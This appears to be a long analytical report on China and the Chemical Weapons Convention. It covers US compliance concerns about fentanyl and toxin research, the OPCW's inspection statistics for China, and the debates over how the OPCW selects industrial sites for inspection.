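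In 2022 the U.S. State Department reported that scientists at a Chinese military institute had shown interest in military uses of these drugs and were making and testing them. The report said researchers at military medical institutions were also studying "diverse families of potent toxins". The department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) names fentanyl and also cites research on animal venoms and marine toxins. In bilateral talks in November 2023, American officials went a little further and referred to China's "potential development of aerosolized fentanyl".

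The public evidence concerns research and does not amount to an accusation that China has made or stored a weapon. Much of that research would also be useful for defence. An army that fears a fentanyl attack needs to know how the aerosol behaves, how to detect it and how to treat people who have inhaled it. Such work is legal if its purpose is protection.

Routine inspections can do little to settle the question. Fentanyl is on none of the treaty's schedules, so inspectors could visit a plant that made it only if the plant was large enough to count as an OCPF. A research institute needs far less fentanyl than such a plant would produce. The schedules name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, and laboratories that make small amounts of either for research need not declare it. The American concern could therefore be justified even if the clean results of inspections at Chinese factories are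 accurate.

China has answered part of the American question. In 2023 it repeated to American officials that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. This describes current police practice, but the question was about military research. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs also says that China opposes research on chemical weapons by any country, and that all inspections have confirmed its compliance.

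China postponed a virtual meeting with the United States on the subject in 2020 for unspecified "technical reasons", and cancelled another planned for early 2022. The two governments discussed compliance in Washington in November 2023, but a year later the United States still had concerns. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, as telling an OPCW conference of "compliance concerns" about China's research on drugs and toxins.

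Toxins also fall under a second treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) raises concerns under that treaty about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions in 2024. It also claims that China ran an offensive biological programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China has never acknowledged such a programme, and the United States says it cannot tell whether China has eliminated it.

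The disputes over Chinese chemical and biological weapons both began with American suspicions about an old programme. In the chemical case, China declared its programme, member states could examine the declaration, and after 14 years the United States accepted most of it. In the biological case, China declared nothing, nobody can inspect, and the United States has reported questions about Chinese compliance since 1993. Two cases prove little, and the United States may have stronger evidence about the biological programme. But the cases suggest that China gained something from its chemical declaration, even though admitting a past programme at first led to more questions.

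### The 2021 decision on aerosols

China's position in a related dispute has added to American suspicion. The treaty lets states use toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including domestic riot control, but its members disagreed about whether this covers drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl.

An example of such use came in 2002, when Russian special forces pumped a gas into a Moscow theatre where armed attackers were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 100 of the hostages died. Russia's health minister said the gas contained derivatives of fentanyl. The danger comes largely from the dose, because people in one room inhale different amounts, and an amount that only puts one person to sleep can kill another.

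The law enforcement exception also creates a problem for arms control. If police may spray these drugs, a government can develop the aerosol, build devices to spread it and keep a stock, all for a permitted purpose. An army could later use the same stock, and no one could tell beforehand from the equipment whether the government intended this.

On 1 December 2021 the Conference of the States Parties voted 85 to 10 to close this gap. It decided that members understand the use of these chemicals as aerosols to be "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The United States had led the effort, partly because it believed Iran and Russia were developing such chemicals as weapons.

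China was among the main opponents. In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria, it argued that Article II permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement as long as their types and quantities fit that purpose, and that the treaty therefore "allows States Parties to choose their own method of law enforcement".

This argument has some basis in the text. Article II permits law enforcement and, apart from the condition on types and quantities, does not say which chemicals police may use. A government could also object that a majority vote should not narrow an exception it accepted when it ratified the convention. Supporters of the decision can reply that the condition on types and quantities already rules out a chemical whose dose nobody can control in a crowd.

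The State Department said in 2022 that China's objection reinforced its concerns. But the vote is weak evidence of a weapons programme. China often resists decisions that extend the OPCW's role by majority vote, as a later section describes in the case of Syria, so it might have opposed this one even if it had no interest in fentanyl. Still, China says its police do not use the freedom it was defending, and its reasons for defending it remain unclear.

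### What "cannot certify" means

The United States has a "compliance concern" about China, the weaker of its two kinds of negative finding. This means that it has reason to think a state may have broken its obligations, but that "factual or legal uncertainty remains". A "violation", or finding of non-compliance, means that it has concluded that the state did break them. The U.S. State Department sets out this distinction in its 2025 report.

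Four members were in the stronger category in the 2024 report:

- **Russia**, since April 2018. The grounds include two assassination attempts with Novichok nerve agents, an undeclared weapons programme, and the use of riot control agents against Ukrainian troops.
- **Syria**, also since April 2018. It used chemical weapons after joining the treaty, and in 2021 the other members suspended its right to vote in the OPCW.
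- **Iran**, since November 2018. Besides the undeclared transfer to Libya, the grounds include incomplete declarations and work on drug-based weapons.
- **Burma**, since 2019. It has not declared a mustard gas programme from the 1980s or destroyed the plant.

The State Department's recent finding on China is also weaker than its findings of 2003 and 2005. In 2003 it assessed that China had an active offensive programme, and in 2005 it identified a violation. Since 2021 it has said only that it cannot vouch for China's compliance.

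### What evidence could settle the doubts

Records and witnesses could answer the question about transfers. Chinese or Albanian shipping papers would be the best evidence, followed by testimony from people who handled the barrels. Chemical analysis might once have helped too, because the impurities in mustard agent depend on the production method. But that would have required Chinese samples for comparison, and both countries have destroyed their stocks. China could resolve most of the question by opening its archives, but nobody can force it to do so.

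Burma's case shows how specific the evidence on an old programme can be. In September 2020 American officials showed Burma's government photographs of the plant, including its reactors, workers filling a storage drum with mustard agent, and the programme's director. They also had details of equipment that Burma had bought abroad. The United States has published nothing comparable about China, even for the allegations of 2003. Despite the evidence, Burma's military did not admit to the programme, so good evidence can convince other governments without producing a confession.

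The most telling evidence that drug research is meant for weapons would be work that makes sense only for a weapon. In 2022 the State Department had "concerns" that Iran was pursuing drug-based agents for offensive purposes. In September 2023 a group of hackers published documents that, according to the State Department, describe an Iranian military university's work on grenades to spread medetomidine, an anaesthetic. Such grenades have no medical use. By its 2024 report the State Department had made the pursuit of drug-based agents one of its grounds for finding Iran in breach, though the documents may not be the only reason for the change. The American findings on China mention no grenades or other delivery devices.

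China could also offer evidence of its own. It could publish the aims of its fentanyl and toxin research, invite foreign scientists to the laboratories, or explain which projects belong to the defensive programme it reports each year. These steps would let other governments check whether the known research fits its stated purpose, though they would not prove that no secret work exists elsewhere.

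### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

Under the treaty, governments with doubts can also request a challenge inspection, which is a stronger tool. Congress evidently had these inspections in mind for such disputes, since the Senate's condition requires the president to report any steps to "initiate challenge inspections" of a state that is not complying. Yet no government has requested one in China, even after the United States alleged a possible hidden stockpile there.

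The State Department's general reason is that governments should, in most cases, try to resolve concerns through diplomacy before turning to challenge inspections. This approach partly worked with China. Talks that began in 1998 improved American understanding of China's declaration, and by 2011 most of the questions had gone.

Diplomacy cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States has not requested a challenge inspection even when diplomacy failed. In 2002 it asked Russia for short-notice visits to sites it suspected of holding undeclared weapons. Russia agreed only to visits at declared sites, and in 2004 it insisted that any other visits be reciprocal. The United States could have demanded an inspection under the treaty, but it continued to negotiate.

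Other likely reasons come from how a challenge inspection works. The accuser must name a site and explain its suspicion, which may expose an informant or an intelligence method. The 2003 finding referred to a "possible" stockpile and gave no location, at least in public. If inspectors had searched the wrong place and found nothing, China would have had an official document in its favour, and the United States would have repeated its embarrassment over the *Yinhe*. China could also have responded by demanding an inspection of an American military site.

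This tool is even less suited to the present concerns. An inspection of a military medical institute might find fentanyl, toxins and scientists who say they are working on antidotes. All of this would be legal for a defensive programme, and inspectors probably could not prove that the programme was offensive unless they also found munitions or written plans for an attack. There is also no site in China to inspect over the barrels in Albania.

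## How are inspections in China carried out, and what have they found?

No government has demanded a challenge inspection in China, so inspectors have learned about Chinese industry through routine visits to sites that China declared. Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, told the Executive Council in March that China had received more than 540 industry inspections, with "zero outstanding issue recorded". Outsiders can check only part of this claim, because the OPCW publishes its inspection findings for all members combined.

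### The laws and offices behind a visit

The Convention binds governments, so China needed its own laws to make companies report their chemicals and admit inspectors. The main one is the 1995 Regulations on Controlled Chemicals. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government amended these regulations in 2011, the detailed rules for applying them in 2018, and the list of controlled chemicals in 2020. Together, the regulations, rules and list govern how companies make, trade, use, store, import and export scheduled chemicals. Chinese officials also use a fourth category, after Schedules 1 to 3, for the unlisted organic chemicals that OCPFs make.

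Companies need permits to make, import or export controlled chemicals and to build plants for them. They must also supply the data for China's annual declarations. The harshest penalties are in the criminal law. In December 2001 China's legislature made it a crime to illegally make, transport, store or use toxic substances in a way that endangers the public. That offence covers a terrorist who stores poison for an attack, but probably not a company that reports the wrong tonnage. Companies may worry more about their permits, because the local officials who enforce the Convention also issue them.

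China's National Authority has two parts. Representatives of 17 government bodies meet to decide policy and coordinate how inspectors are received, while an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does the daily work. Provinces have their own offices, and so do some cities and counties with large chemical industries. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs runs a separate office for the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China.

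Hong Kong and Macao write their own regulations and supervise their own companies. They send their declarations to the OPCW through the central government.

The national office also rehearses inspections. On 29 August 2016 it held a mock inspection at a state-owned petrochemical plant in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, to test whether the region could receive an international team. The office's report on its work that year, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, records that a senior Communist Party official from the ministry supervised the exercise on site. OPCW inspectors did not visit any industrial site in Xinjiang in 2016.

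### What China declares

In March 2015 China declared 1,425 industrial facilities: 38 that handled Schedule 2 chemicals, 176 that handled Schedule 3 chemicals and 1,211 in China's fourth category, according to the office's *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. The total was 1,347 in 2016, or 26% of all the facilities declared worldwide. In 2023 China declared 1,450 sites for 2022. Inspectors could visit 1,390 of them, about 28% of the world total.

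China says it has always filed its declarations on time. If so, it does better than many members, since in 2024 the OPCW received 26 of 102 annual declarations after the deadline.

Companies began filing online with the declarations for 2016, and officials at each level of government manage the data in the same system. The chemistry is harder than the filing. A company has to work out whether it makes a "discrete organic chemical", the treaty's term for almost any identifiable compound of carbon, then choose the right product code and check whether the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. If a plant makes 50 tonnes a year of a single organic compound that contains any of these elements, China must declare the plant, because the threshold is 30 tonnes. Otherwise the general threshold of 200 tonnes applies, and the plant falls below it.

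In response, China compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 of these chemicals in 2018. Each entry gives the chemical's names, standard registry number, product code, formula, structure and main use, and shows whether it contains any of the three elements. The National Authority checked the catalogue with the Secretariat and published it in 2019. In a position paper on industry verification, the People's Republic of China (2023) said that anyone in China or abroad could download it free, and suggested that the Secretariat build a similar database for all members. The catalogue is one of the clearer signs that China puts real work into its declarations, because companies can less easily claim that they did not know their products counted.

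### How many inspections, and of what?

The table shows China's own running totals. Those for 2015 and 2016 come from the implementation office's annual reports, and the one for April 2023 comes from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The total for the end of 2024 comes from the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). For 2015 and 2016, the industry column is the total minus the inspections of Japanese weapons.

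| Date | All inspections | Industry | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 429 | 329 | 100 |
| End of 2016 | 467 | 360 | 107 |
| April 2023 | 621 | 475 | 146 |
| End of 2024 | 701 | 508 | 193 |
| March 2025 | 710 | Not given | Not given |
| March 2026 | Not given | More than 540 | Not given |

These statistics contain small errors. The foreword to the 2016 report counts 38 inspections that year, 28 of them in industry, but *On-site Inspections by OPCW*, a chapter of the same report, counts 39. The running totals support 38.

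A larger puzzle is that the industry column rises by only 33 between April 2023 and the end of 2024, even though China's delegation to the OPCW reported 33 industry inspections in each of three consecutive years (*Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation*, 2025). The most likely explanation is a change of definition. The 2023 figure covers all Article VI inspections, including those of military laboratories that make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, while the 2024 figure covers only civilian industrial sites.

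China declares two such laboratories, both at its Institute of Chemical Defence. About 24 inspections there since 1997 would explain the difference between the two figures. That number is plausible because the OPCW inspected 11 of the world's 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 2024, and at that rate two laboratories would have received just over 20 inspections since 1997.

This also helps explain the 193 inspections outside civilian industry. At least 159 of them concerned Japan's abandoned weapons. China counted 146 of these by April 2023, and the OPCW carried out another 13 in 2024. Most of the other 34 were probably at the two laboratories, and the rest at Japanese weapons sites later in 2023. China's total of 621 inspections by April 2023 seems to leave out any visits to its former production facilities, since the inspections of industry and of Japanese weapons already add up to that number.

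China may have received more inspections than any other member, but it has received fewer than its share of sites would suggest. The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (OPCW 2015), and by the end of that year China had hosted roughly one in nine of all industry inspections. In 2016 China had 26% of the declared facilities but received 12% of the industry inspections. In 2024 it had about 27% of the sites open to inspection and received 17% of the inspections. A site in China had about a 2.4% chance of being inspected that year, compared with about 4.5% elsewhere. The main reason is the treaty's limit on inspections per country, which the next section explains.

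Most inspections in China take place on the eastern coast. In 2016, 18 of the 28 industry inspections were in Jiangsu (nine), Zhejiang (five) and Shandong (four).

### The pandemic

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It carried out only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, and China probably hosted very few of them. China received 75 industry inspections from 2018 to 2022, including 15 in 2022, which leaves 60 for 2018 to 2021. If it received about 30 a year in 2018 and 2019, close to its earlier pace, it would have received almost none in 2020 and 2021.

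In early 2022, while China still had strict border controls, it agreed with the Secretariat on a temporary arrangement. Inspectors visited 14 Schedule 2 sites and one Schedule 1 facility that year, but no Schedule 3 sites or OCPFs, so the limited visits went to the riskier categories.

China made several exceptions to its usual practice. It opened five temporary points of entry, admitted inspectors during public holidays and let them work for two consecutive weeks. It also allowed one team to inspect Schedule 2 sites in different provinces on the same trip. The OPCW calls such trips sequential inspections and uses them to save money. The Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2025) says China pays more than 20% of the organization's budget, so China benefits from the savings too.

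China accepted an online inspection of the Japanese weapons in October 2022, and inspectors returned in person in April 2023. An online inspection is a weaker check because the hosts hold the camera and the inspectors see only what it shows.

China says that all types of inspection returned to their pre-pandemic level in 2023. It receives 33 industry inspections a year, slightly more than before the pandemic, even though the OPCW carried out only 196 worldwide in 2023 and 200 in 2024.

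### What the inspectors found

The OPCW recorded no uncertainties anywhere in 2024, including in China. For the whole period since 1997, the favourable account comes from the Chinese government. Its delegation said in November 2025 that more than 500 industry inspections had passed "without a single issue requiring further attention", which is the OPCW's term for the middle of its three grades of problem.

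Inspectors recorded such issues after 11 of 200 inspections worldwide in 2024, or 5.5%. At that rate, China's 33 inspections would have produced about two, with roughly a 15% chance of none, so one clean year would be unremarkable. But 500 inspections would have produced about 27. If the worldwide rate was anything like 5.5% in earlier years, luck cannot explain a clean record over nearly three decades.

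Preparation could partly explain why China reports no problems. It has a catalogue to consult, holds rehearsals, and has several levels of officials who can correct a declaration before inspectors arrive. Beijing may also be counting only problems that remain open. Shen's phrase in March 2026, "zero outstanding issue", would fit that reading, but four months earlier the delegation said there had never been any issues. The inspection reports that could settle the question are confidential.

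None of these statements covers requests for further information, the mildest grade, which followed 108 of the 200 inspections worldwide in 2024. China has almost certainly received some. At the worldwide rate, about 18 of its 33 inspections that year would have led to a correction in the next declaration.

Citing the Secretariat's findings for all members, China listed the entries that governments most often get wrong:

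- the main activities at a site
- the production capacity for Schedule 2 chemicals
- the product codes for organic chemicals
- the approximate number of plants making organic chemicals, or making those that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine

These look more like classification problems than attempts to hide a weapons plant, but they can still waste an inspection. In 2024, three teams arrived at OCPFs and found that the sites were not subject to inspection, because of mistakes in the declarations.

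China also defends governments whose trade figures do not match, arguing that most mismatches arise because countries add up imports and exports differently or record a shipment made around the new year in different years. It wants the Secretariat to set common rules. China's explanation is plausible, but a diverted shipment would also cause a mismatch, and common rules would make the diversion easier to notice.

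Neither China nor the OPCW has published a case in which a Chinese plant refused inspectors access or a sample. But in its 2023 position paper, China asked the OPCW to reduce "ambiguity and arbitrary discretion" when inspectors evaluate results, and to settle disputes in ways that disrupt production less. China gave no examples, but it would be unlikely to ask for this if its officials had never argued with inspectors over a finding.

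### How intrusive are the visits?

Inspections of most Chinese plants are short and very rare. Of the 28 industry inspections in 2016, 20 were at Schedule 3 sites or sites in China's fourth category, where a visit lasts at most 24 hours and normally covers one year of records. The other eight were at Schedule 2 sites, where a visit lasts at most 96 hours and normally covers three years of records.

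The chance of a visit also varies widely by category. At the 2015 pace, inspectors would visit each Chinese Schedule 2 facility about once every five years and each Schedule 3 facility about once every 16. In the fourth category, they visited 9 of 1,211 facilities that year, which works out to one visit per facility every 135 years. Inspectors now come somewhat more often, but even at 33 visits a year they would need 42 years to cover all 1,390 sites.

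The total inspection effort in China is small for the world's largest chemical industry. An average industry inspection in 2024 took about 11 inspector-days (the number of inspectors multiplied by the days they worked). If inspections in China took the same time, 33 of them would total about 370 inspector-days, roughly equivalent to having one inspector in the country year-round.

Sampling in China is rare too. Inspectors took and analysed samples on site once in 2015, according to the 2015 report, and once in 2016. Both cases were at Schedule 2 facilities, which had seven inspections in 2015 and eight in 2016, so sampling was a real possibility during a Schedule 2 inspection in those years.

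Sampling is rare partly because of its cost. The OPCW first tried sampling at Schedule 2 sites between September 2006 and March 2008, with one inspection in each of 13 countries. According to the OPCW's report on the trial, *关于附表 2 取样和分析启动期的报告* (2008), sampling added about €15,000 to the cost of each visit because the teams were larger and had to bring their own instruments. The inspectors found no undeclared scheduled chemicals at any of the 13 sites.

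China does not oppose sampling. In 2023 it encouraged the Secretariat to improve its equipment and analytical capacity, but it wanted on-site analysis to focus on the riskier Schedule 2 sites because of the cost. That is a sensible use of a small budget, but inspectors would rarely analyse samples at OCPFs, which make up most of China's declared industry.

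## Who decides which Chinese plants are inspected?

China's wish to limit sampling to the riskier plants is part of a longer dispute over which plants inspectors should visit. The Secretariat chooses the plants, and neither China nor any rival government can do so directly. For Schedule 2 sites, the Secretariat assesses the risk at each one and decides how often to return. It picks Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs in a random draw that makes some more likely to be chosen than others.

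When choosing Schedule 2 sites to inspect, the treaty requires the Secretariat to consider how dangerous the chemical is, the features of the site, what the company does there, and the results of earlier visits. Inspectors went to 49 Schedule 2 sites and 130 OCPFs in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

### How the random draw works

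A 2008 OPCW conference paper lists the treaty's three weighting factors for OCPFs: "equitable geographical distribution", the information the Secretariat has about each site and its activities, and "proposals by States Parties". The treaty applies only the first two to Schedule 3 sites.

Member states have not agreed on how their own proposals should count in the selection, so the Secretariat leaves them out and calls its method "interim". This probably suits China, because another government might have used such proposals to steer inspectors towards particular Chinese plants.

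The Secretariat has changed how it selects plants several times. According to OPCW slides, when OCPF inspections began in 2000, it first picked a country, with equal odds for each, and then a plant in that country. A country's only OCPF was therefore a thousand times more likely to be picked than any given OCPF in a country with a thousand. In 2008 the Secretariat switched to a single draw that took account of how many plants a country had and how relevant they were to the treaty.

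The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) kept the single draw but aimed it more at relevant sites, starting with the inspections of 2012. It gives each OCPF a relevance score based on these features:

- the number of plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals
- yearly output, with the highest weight for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, presumably because the largest plants tend to make one bulk product and are harder to adapt
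- whether any plant makes compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which raises that factor from 1 to 7
- the type of product, weighted 1, 3 or 7
- the time since the last inspection, if it was within the past ten years

The Secretariat then sorts each country's uninspected OCPFs into thirds by score. The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D. The Secretariat sets aside some inspections for pool D, then assigns 85% of the rest to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. Pool C gets a share for deterrence, so that even a plant with a very low score might get a visit.

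Within each pool, a country with *n* sites gets 1 + ½√*n* geographical points and 1 + ½√*S* technical points, where *S* is the sum of its sites' relevance scores. Its chance in each draw is the average of its share of all the geographical points and its share of all the technical points. Each of its sites gets an equal share of the geographical part of that chance and a share of the technical part in proportion to its score.

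The square roots favour countries with few sites. Suppose one country has a single site in the pool, with a score of 1, and another has 100 sites that each score 100. The first country gets 1.5 geographical points for its one site, while the second gets 6, or 0.06 per site. The first also gets 1.5 technical points, while the second gets 51, or 0.51 per site. The lone site is therefore more likely to be selected than any single site in the second country, by a factor of 25 on geographical points and about three on technical points, even though its score is a hundredth of theirs.

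This probably explains a weakness the Secretariat found in its own results. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) concluded that the relevance score had little effect on which sites were selected within a pool. For the 2022 inspections, low-scoring sites made up 14% of those available in pool A but 25% of those selected. In an earlier report, the OPCW (2021) had said the calculation "should be optimised" to better target the most relevant sites. The 2023 report repeated the finding but not that recommendation.

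Overall, the pools do shift inspections toward higher-scoring sites. Sites with scores of 100 or more made up 22% of all OCPFs open to inspection, and the plan for 2022 gave them 40% of the inspections. In 2011 the Secretariat had expected them to get 54%.

Governments also influence the draw through what they declare. The relevance score depends on the declared product codes, the number of plants, and the presence of phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. A dishonest government could lower a plant's score by misreporting them, although an inspector who visited would have a good chance of noticing.

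### The annual limit

The treaty limits how many inspections a country can receive each year at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs combined. The maximum is three plus 5% of the sites it has declared in those two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. No OCPF may receive more than two inspections in a year.

| Declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs | Three plus 5% | Annual limit | Inspections per site at the limit |
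|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,200 | 63 | 20 | 1.7% |
| 1,387 (China, 2015) | 72 | 20 | 1.4% |

The ceiling of 20 affects only countries with more than 340 sites, and China has about four times that many. Without the ceiling, the 5% rule would have allowed 72 such inspections in China in 2015.

China appears to reach the limit regularly. Its inspections in the two categories came to about 20 in 2015 and exactly 20 in 2016.

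When a country reaches its limit, the Secretariat passes the remaining inspections to other countries in the order of the draw. The OPCW measured the effect for 2022 by comparing the number of sites in each country with the number the draw selected there. The correlation was 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match, but it fell to 0.89 for the inspections the Secretariat planned after applying the limits.

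Below the limit, the number of OCPF inspections a country gets depends a lot on chance. In 2022, countries with between 105 and 160 OCPFs were due to receive from two to nine inspections each.

Deterrence depends mainly on the chance that inspectors will visit the particular plant a government might misuse. At 1.4% a year, a Chinese plant has about a 7% chance of at least one visit in five years. In a country with 100 sites and the full eight inspections a year, the chance is about 34%. Inspectors could also fail to notice misuse during a visit.

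These are averages, and a plant that makes phosphorus compounds is more likely than most to be selected. But the scoring method is public, so a government that wanted to cheat could choose a plant with a low score or one that inspectors had just visited. The risk would be larger if it needed several plants. If it used ten, there would be about a 50% chance that inspectors would visit at least one within five years.

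The limit therefore weakens routine inspection most in the countries with the largest chemical industries. It also keeps those countries from taking up most of a small inspection budget.

### The makers of flame retardants

The treaty has no such national limit for Schedule 2 sites. China receives 33 industry inspections a year, and at most 20 of them can be at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. At least 13 must therefore be at Schedule 2 sites or at China's two military laboratories. Any additional inspections will also have to be at these sites, which is probably one reason China wants to change how the Secretariat chooses Schedule 2 sites.

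Its main complaint is about a family of chemicals listed as 2B04, which contain a phosphorus atom bonded to a single small carbon group. Sarin has the same kind of bond, and at least one common flame retardant in the family, dimethyl methylphosphonate, can also be used to make sarin.

Demand for these flame retardants has grown for reasons unrelated to weapons. A 2023 OPCW working paper traces part of the growth to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Foam makers replaced the banned gases with more flammable ones, so the foam needed more flame retardant, and several of the best are 2B04 chemicals. Buyers have also been turning away from older flame retardants containing chlorine or bromine over health and environmental concerns.

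In its 2023 position paper, China said, citing the Secretariat, that 2B04 plants now make up 60–70% of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. It asked the Secretariat to review the risk at these plants and inspect them less often. It also wanted the Secretariat to choose Schedule 2 sites for repeat inspections strictly by risk, with none of the random selection it uses for the other categories.

China added that the treaty's guidelines reserve Schedule 2 for chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and that some listed chemicals no longer fit that description. It asked only for more research on this. But if members moved the flame retardants to Schedule 3, visits to the plants that make them would count towards the limit of 20, and China might receive fewer inspections in total.

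China's request for a review has a good basis in the treaty, which requires the Secretariat to consider the danger of each chemical. There is also a practical argument for a review. If inspectors had spread their 49 Schedule 2 visits in 2025 evenly across sites, about 30 would have gone to flame-retardant plants, leaving fewer than 20 for all other Schedule 2 chemicals.

On the other hand, the same rule requires the Secretariat to consider the site and its activities, so treating the whole family as lower-risk would be hard to justify. A plant with tonnes of a sarin ingredient still poses a risk even if its customers make foam. In November 2018 OPCW inspectors detected a chemical from this family (2B04) at a Syrian government research centre, and six years later Syria had still not explained it. The case shows why inspectors take an interest in these chemicals, but it isn't evidence that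 flame-retardant factories divert their products, because the centre was not such a factory.

A review could separate flame retardants that would be useful for making nerve agents from those that would not. China's paper does not make this distinction or give the number of Chinese plants that would receive fewer visits.

### The "tipping point"

For OCPFs, China is concerned that the Secretariat will run out of countries with uninspected plants. The Secretariat selects most sites for inspection from pools A, B and C, which hold only uninspected sites, and each site moves to pool D after a visit. A country with a handful of OCPFs soon has none left in pools A, B and C, while a country with a thousand would take decades to reach that point.

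According to the OPCW, 79 countries had industrial sites open to inspection in 2022, but three-quarters of those countries had few or no uninspected "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) left. The Secretariat expected another 15 countries to reach that point within a few years, leaving only four or five with large numbers of uninspected OCPFs. China is almost certainly one of them.

China called this a "tipping point" and, again citing the Secretariat, expected it between 2028 and 2031. By then the number of countries with uninspected OCPFs would have fallen from 50 to 30. China warned that inspections would become even more unevenly spread.

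The prediction seems sound, but the annual limit protects China from most of the effect. If China already receives 20 inspections a year at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, it cannot receive more. Five large countries could receive at most 100 in total, and the Secretariat carried out 140 in these categories in 2025, so at least 40 would still have to go elsewhere. The burden would be heavier for countries that still have uninspected plants but are below their limits. China could expect to stay at its limit every year, while many other countries received few inspections.

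To prevent this, China proposed that the Secretariat treat an OCPF as uninspected again once enough time had passed since its first inspection, but did not say how long that should be. Sites inspected long ago would return to the main pools, and so would countries that had dropped out of them. Other repeat inspections would focus on plants where inspectors had found problems, or where output or the number of facilities had changed a lot.

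China's proposal would fix a gap in deterrence. A plant that inspectors visited in 2005 may have new owners, equipment and products, yet inspectors are now much less likely to visit it than a plant they have never seen. Repeat visits made up only 16 of the 162 OCPF inspections planned for 2022, down from 34 of 169 in 2020. The Secretariat changed the selection method in 2019 to make inspectors less likely to return to a plant soon after a visit. The proposal is compatible with that change because it would apply only to plants that inspectors visited long ago.

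The drawback would be fewer first visits, and many of the plants that have never been inspected are in China. Roughly 1,390 Chinese sites are open to inspection, and China had received 508 civilian inspections by the end of 2024. Even if each inspection had been at a different site that is still operating, about 880 sites would never have been inspected. The true number must be higher, since inspectors have visited some sites more than once. Under China's plan, the same inspections would be shared between these plants and previously inspected sites all over the world.

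China also cited a 2011 Executive Council guideline that the time between two industry inspections "in any one State Party" should not exceed about eight years. The words China quotes refer to visits to a country, so they support its wish to keep small countries in the draw, but they do not require inspectors to return to any particular plant.

### Is geography the "primary" factor?

China also said that equitable geographical distribution "should be the primary weighting factor" for OCPFs, citing the treaty's list of factors as its authority. Geography comes first on that list, but the treaty does not rank the factors or give them percentages. The Secretariat's method gives geography and site information equal influence. China's position is therefore a proposal for how to apply the treaty rather than a requirement of its text.

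The treaty also does not define "equitable". It could mean that every country should receive some inspections, or that each country should receive them in proportion to the size of its industry. China clearly means the first. Under the second, China would receive more inspections, because its share of inspections is well below its share of sites.

The draw already gives geography more influence than its equal weights suggest. The square roots increase the share of inspections going to countries with few sites, even in the half of the calculation meant to measure relevance, and the annual limit then moves more inspections away from the largest countries. In 2022 the Asian group had 59% of the OCPFs open to inspection and was due to receive 51% of the inspections. Eastern Europe had 4% of the sites and was due to receive 8% of the inspections.

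Western governments have been the main supporters of choosing plants by risk, but others have supported it too. The members' review conference in 2008 noted that it was desirable to direct inspections towards more relevant OCPFs, and the Executive Council said much the same in 2010. The ambassadors of Malaysia and the Netherlands, Fauziah Mohamad Taib and Pieter de Savornin Lohman, recommended the present pools in 2011.

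The reasoning is that OCPFs differ widely in how easily someone could adapt them to make chemical weapons. A flexible plant that already handles phosphorus or fluorine compounds is much closer to a weapons plant than one that makes methanol all year. Inspectors can visit only 3% of these sites annually, so each visit to a methanol plant leaves one fewer for more dangerous plants.

Supporters of spreading inspections across countries can reply that a relevance score measures what a plant could do but not what its government intends. Syria, the clearest case of cheating, never had one of the world's largest chemical industries. Regular visits to small countries also give their governments a reason to keep declarations accurate. Countries that receive most of the inspections may lose patience if others receive almost none.

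The Secretariat could reduce the conflict between the two aims by using geography to decide how many inspections each country gets and relying much more on relevance to choose the plants within it. In its paper, China partly allows for this by asking the Secretariat to consider the risk at each site as well as geography. Under this approach, China would receive about the same number of inspections, but at plants where other governments would learn more from a visit.

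China's worry about balance is reasonable, given the numbers. The Council's 2011 guideline sets a target of inspections in at least half of the countries with industrial sites open to inspection, and preferably 60%. The OPCW (2020) reported that its method had "just about" reached this goal in 2019. The plan for 2022 covered 42 of 79 countries, or 53%. In 2025 inspectors went to 39 countries, just under half if the number with such sites was still 80, as it was at the end of 2024.

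### Decisions up to 2026

Members have discussed China's concerns but have not publicly settled them. In 2024 they held consultations on how the Secretariat assesses risk at Schedule 2 sites and on how well the OCPF draw was working. The Council heard another report on industry consultations in March 2026, but the verification items in the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) include no decision to change either selection rule.

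They have made more progress on the number of inspections. The OPCW's budget decision of November 2025 covers 2026 and 2027. The Secretariat plans 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241, the number before the pandemic, in 2027. India (2025) urged the Secretariat to carry out all 241 and described this as a restoration rather than an increase. The UK also supported the higher number in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

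The Secretariat may not be able to do this many inspections. The Director-General told the Council in March 2026 that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might keep it from completing even that year's 210.

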